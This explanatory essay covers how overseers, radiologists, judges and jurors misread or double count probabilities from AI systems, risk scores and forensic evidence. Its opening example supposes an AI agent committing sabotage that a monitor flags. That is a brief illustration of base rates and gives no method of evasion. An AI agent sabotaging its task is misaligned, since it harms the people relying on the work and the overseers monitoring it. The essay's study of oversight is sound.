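Overseers face the screening problem whenever they look for something rare. Suppose an AI monitor checks an agent's actions for sabotage, one action in 1,000 is sabotage, and the monitor catches every case but also flags 5% of harmless actions. A flagged action then has about a 2% chance of being sabotage, but an overseer who hears that the monitor clears 95% of harmless actions may assume that it probably is sabotage. The flagged action may still be worth investigating if missing sabotage is more than about 50 times as bad as having to do a check.

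An AI system can do this calculation itself and report "2%". It can also do other calculations that experts get wrong. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) found that 78% of 215 physicians thought an outcome that required two events was more likely than at least one of those events, which is impossible.

Correct arithmetic can still produce a wrong probability if the inputs are wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave Morgan's survey to GPT-4, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Its median answer to the screening problem was the correct 2%. But it put the chance of heart disease after a positive exercise test at 69%, almost the same as the practitioners, and the chance of a urinary infection after a positive culture at 90%,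 worse than theirs.

Even if the system's final probability is right, an overseer can misinterpret it by counting the same evidence again. An overseer who sees "2%", remembers that the monitor raised a flag, and multiplies the odds by 20 again will get 29%. One who thinks "but sabotage is rare" and applies the base rate a second time will get about 0.002%, and will probably ignore the flag. Using counts of people does little to prevent these errors, because counts simplify a calculation that the system has already done. In LeClerc's road-salting experiment, which also gave participants the chance of freezing directly, "days in 100" worked no better than a percentage.

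The clinicians in the flu experiment had similar treatment thresholds whether they estimated the probability themselves or were given it, which suggests that people can act on a supplied probability without systematically distorting it. But they had only a short written description of each patient, and the risk score had already used the symptoms described. Unlike a doctor with a real patient, they had almost no evidence of their own to add.

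## How radiologists combine an AI system's probabilities with their own reading

Unlike the clinicians in the flu experiment, a radiologist who sees an AI system's probability also has her own evidence from the X-ray and perhaps the patient's history. She has to work out how much this evidence should change that probability. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists do this. The paper was first released in 2023, and the figures here come from the August 2026 version.

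### The experiment

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to show how probable it was and, where relevant, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and an abnormality of the heart or the central chest.

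Each radiologist read X-rays in four conditions: with no other information, with the AI system's probabilities, with the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and with both. The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so it did not have the clinical history.

Agarwal and colleagues assigned the cases in three ways, because each has a weakness that another makes up for.

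| Radiologists | What each one read | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition | Nobody can remember a case | No reader sees the same X-ray with and without AI |
| 33, in Vietnam | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Compares a reader with herself on the same X-ray | She may remember the earlier number |
| 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | Her first reading can't be affected by the AI system | A second look might help by itself |

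Memory of earlier sessions doesn't seem to have mattered much. Radiologists in the second group moved their reports towards the AI system's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

Before starting, the radiologists read about how the AI system worked and how its accuracy compared with that of radiologists in earlier research. They looked at 50 example X-rays with the system's probabilities, and had to answer every question correctly in a short test of the instructions. The questions included whether the system used the clinical history and what a probability of 80% meant. They therefore had more help than most overseers get with the first of the four steps, knowing what a number refers to.

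Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the assessments of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience. The specialists saw the X-rays and the patients' histories. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%.

The AI system's probabilities were probably not calibrated. The paper's appendix corrects the radiologists' reports for poor calibration, but doesn't check how often a finding was present when the AI system gave it a probability of, say, 40%. The averages suggest that the AI system's probabilities were too high. Among the cases shown to the first group, its average probability was about 31%, while the panel found the two main conditions in only about 15% of cases. The experiment is good evidence about how experts use an informative probability,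 but it doesn't show how they would have used a calibrated one.

### Good advice that did not help

The AI system alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here is measured by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a patient with a finding gets a higher probability than a patient without it. The AI system's AUC was 0.85. A statistical formula that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' unaided reports reached 0.88, so the radiologists had noticed things that the AI system missed.

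Without the AI system's help, the radiologists' reports differed from its probabilities by about 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the probabilities reduced this gap by 18.3% but brought the reports no closer to the panel's verdicts, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced the average error by 4%. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI system's probabilities. Some radiologists could win a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference.

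In the average, gains on some cases cancelled out losses on others. Seeing the AI system's probability for a finding made the radiologists more accurate when it was below 20% and less accurate when it was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists who had been unsure about a finding did better with the AI system, while those who had been confident that it was absent did worse.

An ideal reasoner would not show this pattern. By Good's theorem, she never expects free information to make her do worse, and this holds for the middling probabilities alone as well as for all the probabilities together. If a reported 40% were uninformative, she could ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have misread the middling probabilities or combined them badly with their own evidence.

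### Adding evidence in log-odds

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that the economist David Grether developed in 1980 and later extended. It describes how a reader reaches her final estimate:

log-odds of final estimate = b × (AI system's evidence) + d × (log-odds of her own estimate).

Here the displayed probability serves as a test result, and the AI system's evidence is the logarithm of that result's likelihood ratio, given everything the reader already knows. The weights b and d show how heavily the reader weighs each kind of evidence. An ideal reader has b = d = 1, because she counts all the evidence once, at full strength.

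A radiologist can give the AI system's evidence too little weight compared with her own, so that b is less than d. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect". She can also misjudge the evidence itself by treating the AI system's probability as independent of her own reading when both come partly from the same image. They call this form of double counting "signal dependence neglect".

Suppose half of all patients have a finding. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The AI system gives 80% for the same X-ray, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two relied on entirely separate evidence, she could multiply the odds to get 28 to 3, or about 90%. But if the AI system has already taken account of everything she noticed, and of some other features too, the right answer is 80%, because her reading adds nothing.

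The table shows this case and two others. In all three, the base rate is 50% and the AI system's evidence includes the reader's. The third column is for a reader who understands the overlap but gives the AI system's additional evidence half the weight it deserves.

| Reader's own estimate | AI system's estimate, which is also the right answer | Reader who underweights | Reader who double counts |
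|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 97% |
| 70% | 60% | 65% | 78% |

A radiologist who gives the AI system's probability too little weight always ends up between her own estimate and the correct combined estimate. If this moves her across her decision threshold, the correct estimate is across it too, so she only changes decisions that she should change. She gains less from the AI system than she could, but it never makes her worse off.

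The reader who double counts can overshoot, as in the first row, or move in the wrong direction, as in the other two. In the last row, the AI system has examined everything she saw and reports a probability of 60%, which is lower than hers. She should become less confident, but she takes the 60% as support because it is above the base rate, and becomes more confident. If her threshold for treatment is 75%, she will now treat a patient whom she would rightly have left untreated without the AI system.

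Agarwal and colleagues prove both results in general. The proof that underweighting is harmless assumes that the reader still gives her own evidence full weight. It also doesn't cover overweighting the AI system's evidence, which can lead to harmful changes even if the reader understands the overlap.

### Which mistakes the radiologists made

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the second and third groups, in which the same radiologist read the same X-ray with and without the AI system. They took the radiologist's own log-odds from her unaided report, then used a machine-learning model to estimate how often the panel found the condition for each combination of unaided report and AI probability. An ideal reader would report this estimated probability. The difference in log-odds between it and the radiologist's own estimate is what the AI system adds to her knowledge. They also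 measured the AI system's evidence as a reader who double counts would, using only its probability and the base rate, and tested which measure better predicted the radiologists' AI-assisted reports.

The version with double counting fitted much better. In that version, the radiologists gave nearly full weight to their own evidence (d = 0.88) and about a quarter of full weight to the AI system's (b = 0.26). The weights varied between radiologists, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI system's help.

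An example with a base rate of 15%, close to the real one, shows how these weights can lead to harm. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of a finding at 40%. The AI system takes account of everything she noticed and gives a calibrated 30%, so she should lower her estimate to 30%. But 30% is twice the base rate, so if she treats it as separate evidence, it seems to support her suspicion. With the estimated weights, she raises her estimate to 47%. Similarly, in the real reports, seeing an AI probability between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although it would have lowered an ideal reader's.

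The evidence for underweighting is weaker than the evidence for double counting. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' unaided reports for poor calibration and estimated the model again, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, making the two weights almost equal, but the version with double counting still fitted best.

Giving the AI system's evidence a low weight may also be partly sensible. In the example with estimates of 70% and 80%, a reader who wrongly treats the two as independent still reaches the right answer of 80% if she gives the AI system's evidence a weight of 0.39. A habit of discounting advice may therefore protect people from some double counting. But no single discount works for every case, because when the AI system's probability is lower than the reader's, it should lower her estimate even if it is above the base rate. Training radiologists to trust the AI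 system more, without teaching them about the overlap, could make their estimates worse.

### Bad arithmetic or wrong beliefs

The model describes the radiologists' reports but can't show their reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or combined it well but held wrong beliefs about the AI system. A radiologist who underestimates the system's accuracy should give it less weight, and one who thinks it looks at different features of an X-ray from the ones she notices should treat its probability as separate evidence.

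The training included figures for the AI system's accuracy, which made some wrong beliefs less likely, and only 16% of the radiologists said afterwards that they thought the system was inaccurate. But they did not learn how often its errors coincided with their own, which they needed to know to allow for the overlap. The overlap in the data was large. Even among patients without a finding, the radiologists' unaided estimates were higher when the AI system's probability was higher, so similar features were misleading both.

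If the AI system's probabilities were too high, as the averages suggest, some of the harm could also come from radiologists taking them at face value. Suppose findings that the AI system puts at 40% are really present 20% of the time. With a base rate of 15%, a true 40% would multiply the odds by 3.8, but a true 20% would multiply them by only 1.4. A radiologist who believed the displayed number would raise her estimate far too much, even if she fully understood the overlap. This would happen most with middling probabilities, where the radiologists did worse. The ideal reader in the analysis doesn't make this mistake, because her estimates are based on how often the panel found the condition.

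When the AI system gave very low probabilities, radiologists lowered their estimates on average, and they improved. This fits poorly with the rival explanation that radiologists who fear being sued for a missed disease let the AI system raise their estimates but never lower them.

The remedy depends on whether the radiologists had wrong beliefs or did the arithmetic badly. If they had wrong beliefs, it might be enough to give them a table showing how often each displayed probability was right and how often the AI system and a typical radiologist made the same mistake. If they knew all this and still combined the numbers badly, a program would have to combine them instead. Researchers could give one group such a table and test whether the harm from middling probabilities disappears.

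### One reader for each case

The radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing the AI system's probabilities, so Agarwal and colleagues asked who should decide each case. For each level of AI probability, they compared the AI system alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI system's help. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and, based on the radiologists' own choices, counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. They then varied the cost of a missed finding.

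For airspace opacity, the AI system should decide nearly all cases if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take over more of the doubtful cases, up to 51% of all cases, usually without seeing the AI system's probability. Seeing a very low probability from the AI system makes a radiologist more accurate, but the AI system alone is still more accurate. The assignment of cases that minimizes errors also saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided.

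This routes cases by confidence, as Jain and colleagues' fixed rule did for fact-checking. It works here because the radiologists make mistakes when they combine the evidence. If they combined it perfectly, many more cases should go to a radiologist assisted by the AI system once a miss costs more than $100.

The calculation treats each finding separately. A real X-ray may show dozens of conditions, and a radiologist who has to check it for one of them saves little time by leaving another to the AI system. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they get only the ones the AI system was uncertain about, which the experiment could not test.

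### Other standards, newer systems and real hospitals

The AI system's lead over the radiologists depends partly on the standard used to judge them. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the averaged readings of the other participants, the AI system beat only 43–48% of radiologists. On cases where the panel was clearly decided, it beat 61%. The effect of its help also varied with the standard, and in cases read without the history it ranged from about a 3% reduction in average error to a 9% increase. The help brought no large benefit under any of these standards, so the finding that radiologists gained little from the AI system's advice is more secure than the claim that most of them would do better to copy it.

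CheXpert, from 2019, attaches probabilities to a list of findings, but newer systems can draft reports. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals wrote reports on 296 patients, either from scratch or by editing an AI system's draft. Experts gave the edited reports an average score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those written from scratch, and the radiologists finished the edited reports 18.3% faster. Editing a draft doesn't require combining two probabilities, so this result is compatible with the earlier experiment. It suggests that the form of the help matters, though the experts scored the quality of the reports and didn't check them against patients' later health.

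AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or the older GPT-4o. Readers used the advice better when the model's confidence was high. Better-written explanations made them less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. In one case, four of five readers accepted a persuasive but wrong diagnosis of a tumour. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, so its evidence would overlap heavily with that of a reader who had noticed the same things.

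The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also never learned whether they had been right, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, over 117,063 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI system flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned from later results that the flags were usually right, or they may have got used to agreeing. The AI system also gave only a yes or no, so we can't tell from the records how the radiologists would have weighed a probability.

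The best evidence that AI can help radiologists comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported screening with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every scan. The trial counted interval cancers, which come to light after a clear scan and before the next one is due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, which showed that AI support was no worse by the trial's standard. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, AI-supported screening also caught a significantly larger share of cancers than the 73.8% caught by double reading. In both groups,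 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result. AI support also reduced the radiologists' workload.

The trial has a much better measure of accuracy than a panel's opinion, because it counts cancers that later appeared. But it compared two whole screening procedures. In the AI-supported procedure, the AI system's risk score helped determine whether one radiologist or two read a scan, and the radiologists could also see where the system had found something suspicious. The benefit could have come from sending the right scans to two readers, from the readers' use of the AI system's findings, or from both, and the trial can't separate these effects. A hospital that wants to catch more cancers may not need to separate them, but a developer who relies on an overseer to weigh probabilities does.

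### Which radiologists gained

If some radiologists use an AI system's probabilities well, a hospital could show the probabilities only to them, but it would need to identify those radiologists in advance. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, citing an earlier reanalysis of 140 of the participants.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data for all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Martin counted a radiologist's reported probability as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's. By this measure, accuracy was 90.09% without the AI system and 90.61% with it. Martin also compared each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate without help, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more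 from the AI system. Among those with similar gaps between confidence and accuracy, the less accurate gained more.

This makes sense, because someone with a realistic view of her own ability knows better when to defer. But the differences are small. A radiologist whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to her accuracy gained about half a percentage point more than a similarly accurate colleague. Good calibration predicted larger gains only when Martin also accounted for accuracy, and in the subsample of 140 radiologists neither trait had a statistically significant effect. To choose readers this way, a hospital would first have to test each one on many X-rays with known answers, without the AI system's help.

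## How judges and jurors act on probabilities

The radiologists mostly reported probabilities, but a judge who sets bail has to act on one, which is the last of the four steps. After an arrest, she decides whether the defendant can go home on a signed promise to return to court or must first put up money, which many defendants don't have. In many American courts she sees a statistical prediction of how the defendant will behave, and she often has only a few minutes to decide.

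### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a checklist of the defendant's age and eight items from the criminal record. Each item is worth a whole number of points, and cutoffs convert the point totals into scores, as *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes. Two scores run from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. A yes-or-no flag marks a raised risk of violent crime.

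The scores work the same way everywhere, but each place has its own rules for turning them into recommendations. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the rules for Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool recommended release on a signature if both scores were 4 or lower and there was no violence flag. It recommended a small cash bond if the higher score was 5, and a bond of $1,000 or more if either score was 6 or there was a violence flag.

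Kentucky used a different checklist from 2011 to 2013, with totals from 0 to 24. Totals up to 5 counted as "low" risk, 6 to 13 as "moderate" and 14 or more as "high". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that court officers phoned the judge and gave her only the level. She therefore heard "moderate" for a defendant with 6 points and for one with 13, but "high" for one with 14. She could tell that a "moderate" defendant was riskier than a "low" one, but not how likely either was to get into trouble.

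A recommendation hides even more of the probability and adds somebody's decision threshold. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which was 90% of cases. Judges had been granting such release in 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched what judges were already doing. Both cutoffs are consistent with the same predictions, so the choice depends on how bad one thinks jail is compared with a missed court date or a new crime.

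### What "high risk" can mean

The probability behind a risk label can be modest. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) reports PSA results for defendants released in Kentucky. New criminal activity occurred among 20% of those with a score of 5 and 26% of those with the top score of 6. For new violent crime, the rates were 3% and 4%. Under the Dane County rules, a score of 6 leads to a recommendation of a large cash bond, even though about three-quarters of the Kentucky defendants with that score had no new criminal activity.

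New Mexico's figures are similar. In *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023) studied more than 15,000 people charged with felonies and released before trial. Among those with the highest PSA score and the violence flag, 7% were charged with a new violent felony and 71% faced no new charge.

These rates cover only people whom judges chose to release. Judges may have held the defendants who looked most dangerous, so the rates for everyone with a top score could be higher. Police also miss some crimes and arrest some innocent people. Still, a judge who takes "high risk" to mean that a crime is more likely than not would be badly wrong.

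A low probability can still justify detention if the harm is great enough. If jail always prevents the crime, detaining someone with a 26% chance of any new crime makes sense when the crime would be at least nearly four times as bad as the detention. At a 4% chance of violent crime, the crime would have to be at least 25 times as bad. People can reasonably disagree about whether it is, but to have that argument they need the percentage, which the label "high risk" leaves out.

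Even when given as a percentage, a risk score predicts only what will happen if the judge does not intervene, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score*. She also needs to know what would happen if she did. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released without bail, and cash bail would cut one defendant's chance to 10% but leave the other's at 30%. They have the same score, but bail lowers the risk only for the first. Bail could even make some people more likely to offend, for example by causing them to lose their jobs.

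### The same predictions with a new recommendation

Kentucky's 2011 law is a useful test of how labels and advice affect judges. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law changed bail-setting substantially but only slightly increased the number of people released. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes rose somewhat, so the law did not achieve the hoped-for reduction in jailing without an increase in crime.

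Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, while Albright isolated the effect of the recommendation, using about 131,000 cases from a period when the checklist did not change. Most judges were already hearing the risk levels before June 2011, so adding a recommendation should have made little difference if it affects judges only by telling them how risky a defendant is.

The law's recommendation made a large difference. Relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, from a starting rate of 31%. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff score of 14. Before the law, those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because they had the milder label. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage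 points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail just above the cutoff.

One complication was that the law also made judges consider the risk levels, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, based on the jump between "low" and "moderate", where the recommendation was the same on both sides. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff. Lenient bail rose by about 15 points even for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could already see were low-risk.

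Albright's explanation is that judges can avoid some blame by following a recommendation. A judge who releases someone against advice takes the blame alone if he commits a crime, but if the recommendation was to release him, she can put some of the blame on the legislature. Suppose a judge counts every detention, needed or not, as a loss of 1 and a crime by someone she released as a loss of 6, much of it damage to her reputation. She will detain anyone whose risk is above 1/6, or about 17%. If a recommendation to release halves the second loss, her threshold rises to 33%. She will then release a defendant with a 25% risk whom she would otherwise have detained, even though the estimate of his risk is the same.

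The results fit this account, but also others. Judges may have deferred to the legislature's view of how much risk was acceptable, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for overriding, although a reason as short as "flight risk" was enough. Judges who had heard only "moderate" may also have inferred from the new advice that the real probability was lower than they had thought. Albright's study shows that advice has an effect beyond that of the prediction judges already had, but not how much of that effect is due to blame.

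### Two randomised trials

Dane County ran a randomised trial in which the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation only for cases whose number ended in an even digit. The clerk assigned the numbers in order, so nobody could steer a defendant into one group. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first year, each followed for two years. These percentages come from their counts:

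| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Seeing the PSA made almost no difference to judges' decisions overall. But it could have changed which defendants they released without much changing the totals. It is hard to know whether such changes were improvements, because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to pay cash bail would have done if released on a signature.

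Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, get round this by using the random assignment. Count it as an error to release someone on a signature who then offends, or to demand cash from someone who would not have offended. Let R be the share of all defendants who are released on a signature and offend, B the share who have to pay cash, and U the unknown share who would offend if released on a signature. Those who pay cash include U − R people who would have offended, so B − (U − R) would not have. The total error rate is

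R + B − (U − R) = 2R + B − U.

U is the same in both groups, apart from chance, because the case numbers were effectively random, so subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels it out. With the published counts, seeing the PSA reduced errors about new crimes by a little under two percentage points and increased errors about violent crimes by about two. Chance could easily produce either change.

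The judge took some notice of the PSA. Her decisions matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases when she hadn't seen it and 75.5% when she had, but seeing it did not make her decisions more accurate. Always following the recommendation would have been worse, because the tool advised cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it and would have made significantly more errors about missed court dates and violent crime. This calculation treats imposing cash bail needlessly and failing to impose it when needed as equally bad, so someone who cared much more about preventing crime might favour the harsher tool.

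Utah's newer trial had the opposite pattern. Judges in four counties decided 9,855 cases from paper files, without a hearing, and were usually harsher than the PSA. They set cash bail when the PSA would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases where they had not seen the PSA, and in 46.1% of those where they had. Among defendants whom the PSA would have recommended releasing, judges released about 20% without seeing its recommendation and about 28% after seeing it. The shift is noticeable, though judges still rejected most recommendations to release. These percentages from Imai and colleagues are not enough to tell whether the extra releases were wise.

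The wider evidence is weaker. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) concludes that prediction tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but over half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The review treats Dane County as the only randomised field trial, so it leaves out Utah. It also finds little sign that judges follow these tools blindly. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing advice declined over time.

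### A single percentage or a range

Most courts give judges scores or labels, so the field studies can't show what judges would do with a probability. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, gave written cases to 298 American judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Some saw a single risk estimate of 30%, 40% or 50%, and others a range of 30–50%. The form of the estimate had no effect on their release decisions.

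Someone who has to decide at once should usually act the same way on a range of 30–50% as on its midpoint of 40%, so the participants may have been right to ignore the range. Their explanations are more worrying, because they either interpreted the estimates subjectively or made up their own criteria for risk. Two judges who agree about the defendant and the harm of jail may still reach opposite decisions if one thinks 40% is low and the other thinks it is high.

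Rewording the number seems unlikely to fix this. In *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, 246 court professionals made similar recommendations whether they read about the chance of success or of failure, and whether it was given as a probability or a frequency. They were more likely to recommend conditions on release for high-risk than for low-risk defendants when the defendants were white, but not when they were Black.

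### Why judges depart from the score

A judge may override a score because she misjudges the risk, because she has information the tool lacks, because she weighs the two kinds of error differently, or because she fears blame. Only the first is clearly a mistake about probability. The field studies can help tell these reasons apart because each implies a different pattern of decisions.

In a 2018 study of bail decisions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges took their extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk. If judges differed only in how much they disliked crime or feared blame, a stricter judge would detain everyone a lenient judge detains and then the next-riskiest defendants. Judges also tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to detain low-risk people who faced a serious one. Different values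 can't easily explain this, since these judges were required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. They seem to have ranked defendants wrongly because they gave the current charge too much weight. In simulations, an algorithm that ranked defendants better could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

Some judges have useful information of their own. In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared the results of judges' overrides with what would have happened if the judges had followed an algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. Both groups used facts that the algorithm lacked. The successful judges were stricter with defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Less successful judges often jailed people with out-of-state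 addresses, which did little to predict how they would behave. The sample had just 62 judges, so the traits of the best ones are uncertain.

The effect of blame is harder to separate from that of values, because both change the threshold for detention. Blame's effect should depend on which mistakes other people can see. Moore and colleagues point out that when someone on release commits a terrible crime, the press reports the names and asks why he was free. Almost nobody hears about the person who lost his job because he was in jail and would have done no harm if released. When their study showed how few released defendants went on to commit violent felonies, a spokesperson for New Mexico's governor replied that there had been nearly 100 of them, with nearly 100 victims. Both descriptions were accurate, but a judge who expects to be blamed for those cases will use a lower threshold than one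 who thinks about the rate.

Interviews also suggest that judges use scores to protect themselves. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) found that judges in four large courts selectively invoked scores to justify decisions that might attract public criticism. In interviews for *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues), judges in three jurisdictions described a more principled difficulty in reconciling a statistical score with what they learned about the person in front of them. Judges' accounts of their reasons are weaker evidence than their decisions, but they fit Albright's finding that advice matters even when it contains no new prediction.

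An override rate therefore doesn't measure how well people use a tool. In Dane County, many overrides avoided errors that the tool would have made. In the courts that Angelova and colleagues studied, most overrides made outcomes worse. To judge overrides, an evaluator needs to know what happened afterwards and how bad each kind of error is. An overseer who often rejects an AI system's answers may likewise be correcting the system, or she may have learned that her employer punishes only the errors she lets through.

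### What jurors make of a DNA match

Jurors decide whether someone is guilty, so they need probabilities about past events, and predictions of future crime should play no part in their decision. American courts usually keep such predictions for sentencing, but in Belgium and the Netherlands they can be in the case file from the start of the trial, as *Justice at Risk?* explains. The probabilities that jurors properly hear often come from forensic scientists, who may report the probability that a random person's DNA would match a sample from the crime scene.

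Suppose that figure is one in a million, and the culprit could be any of two million men in a city. About two innocent men would match by chance, as well as the culprit, so if there is no other evidence, a man who matches has about a one-in-three chance of being the culprit. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that there is only a one-in-a-million chance he is innocent. As in the screening problem, this confuses the chance of a match if he is innocent with the chance that he is innocent given a match. The DNA still reduces two million suspects to about three, and the defence fallacy is to say that it proves nothing because two other men would match too.

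The likelihood ratio for this match is a million, because the culprit is certain to match and an innocent man has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. If other evidence put the odds of guilt at 1 to 100, the match raises them to 10,000 to 1. But laboratories sometimes mix up samples. If that produces a false match once in 1,000 tests, the likelihood ratio is only about 1,000, however rare the DNA profile is, and the match raises the odds to only about 10 to 1.

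William Thompson and Edward Schumann (1987) tested how students reason about a hair sample that would match 2% of people. About one in five committed the prosecutor's fallacy after reading that an innocent man had a 2% chance of matching. Hardly any did after reading that 2% of people, or 20,000 in a city of a million, would match. When students read one argument based on the prosecutor's fallacy and another based on the defence attorney's fallacy, more of them accepted the defence argument.

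In 2001 Jonathan Koehler found a similar effect with DNA. Mock jurors found a match more convincing when told that the suspect had a 0.1% probability of matching by chance than when told that one in 1,000 people in Houston would match. Koehler's explanation is that the second wording makes it easy to imagine the other people who match. Natural frequencies help people calculate probabilities in screening problems, but each side in a trial can also choose the wording that makes the same evidence look stronger or weaker.

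Jurors also have trouble combining the chance of a coincidence with the chance of a laboratory error. In a 1995 experiment by Koehler, Audrey Chia and Samuel Lindsey, people who heard both a tiny probability of coincidence and a much larger error rate convicted about as often as people who heard only the tiny probability. People who heard a single figure that combined the two convicted less often. The combined risk should be almost the same as the larger one. An expert who reports the two separately leaves jurors to combine them, which many do incorrectly.

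Likelihood ratios don't solve the problem. Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) gave 541 people a case with either DNA or shoeprint evidence, and varied the strength of the match and how the expert described it. Verdicts reflected the strength of the DNA match however the expert described it. With shoeprints, verdicts reflected the strength of the match only when the expert gave the chance of a random match, and not when the expert gave a likelihood ratio or an equivalent phrase. People may already believe that DNA is powerful evidence, but have no similar belief about shoeprints to help them interpret an unfamiliar number. Phrases can also backfire, as Kristy Martire and colleagues found in 2013. Some people who heard that evidence gave "weak" support for guilt became less inclined to think the defendant guilty, when they should have become slightly more inclined to.

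### A witness who is certain

An eyewitness who says "I'm 90% sure that's him" is stating her confidence, much as an AI system does. John Wixted and Gary Wells argued in a 2017 review that this number is very informative under the right conditions. The line-up must contain only one suspect, who doesn't stand out. The officer running it must not know who the suspect is and must warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. The witness must state her confidence as soon as she makes an identification. Under these conditions, identifications made with high confidence are usually right, while those made with low confidence are much less reliable.

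Even then, the accuracy of confident identifications depends on the base rate of guilt among suspects. Suppose witnesses confidently pick out a guilty suspect in 30% of line-ups and an innocent one in 1%. If half of all suspects are guilty, 97% of confident identifications are right. If police put people in line-ups on a hunch and only one suspect in ten is guilty, the figure falls to 77%. The witness is equally confident in both cases, and she has no way of knowing how often the police's suspects are guilty.

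A witness's confidence may also change before the trial. In 1998, Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him. All 352 participants picked somebody, so all of them were wrong. The researchers then told some of them, "Good, you identified the actual suspect." These participants later remembered being much more certain when they chose and having a better view. The remark affected those who denied its influence as much as those who admitted it. It had a smaller effect on people who had stated their confidence before hearing it.

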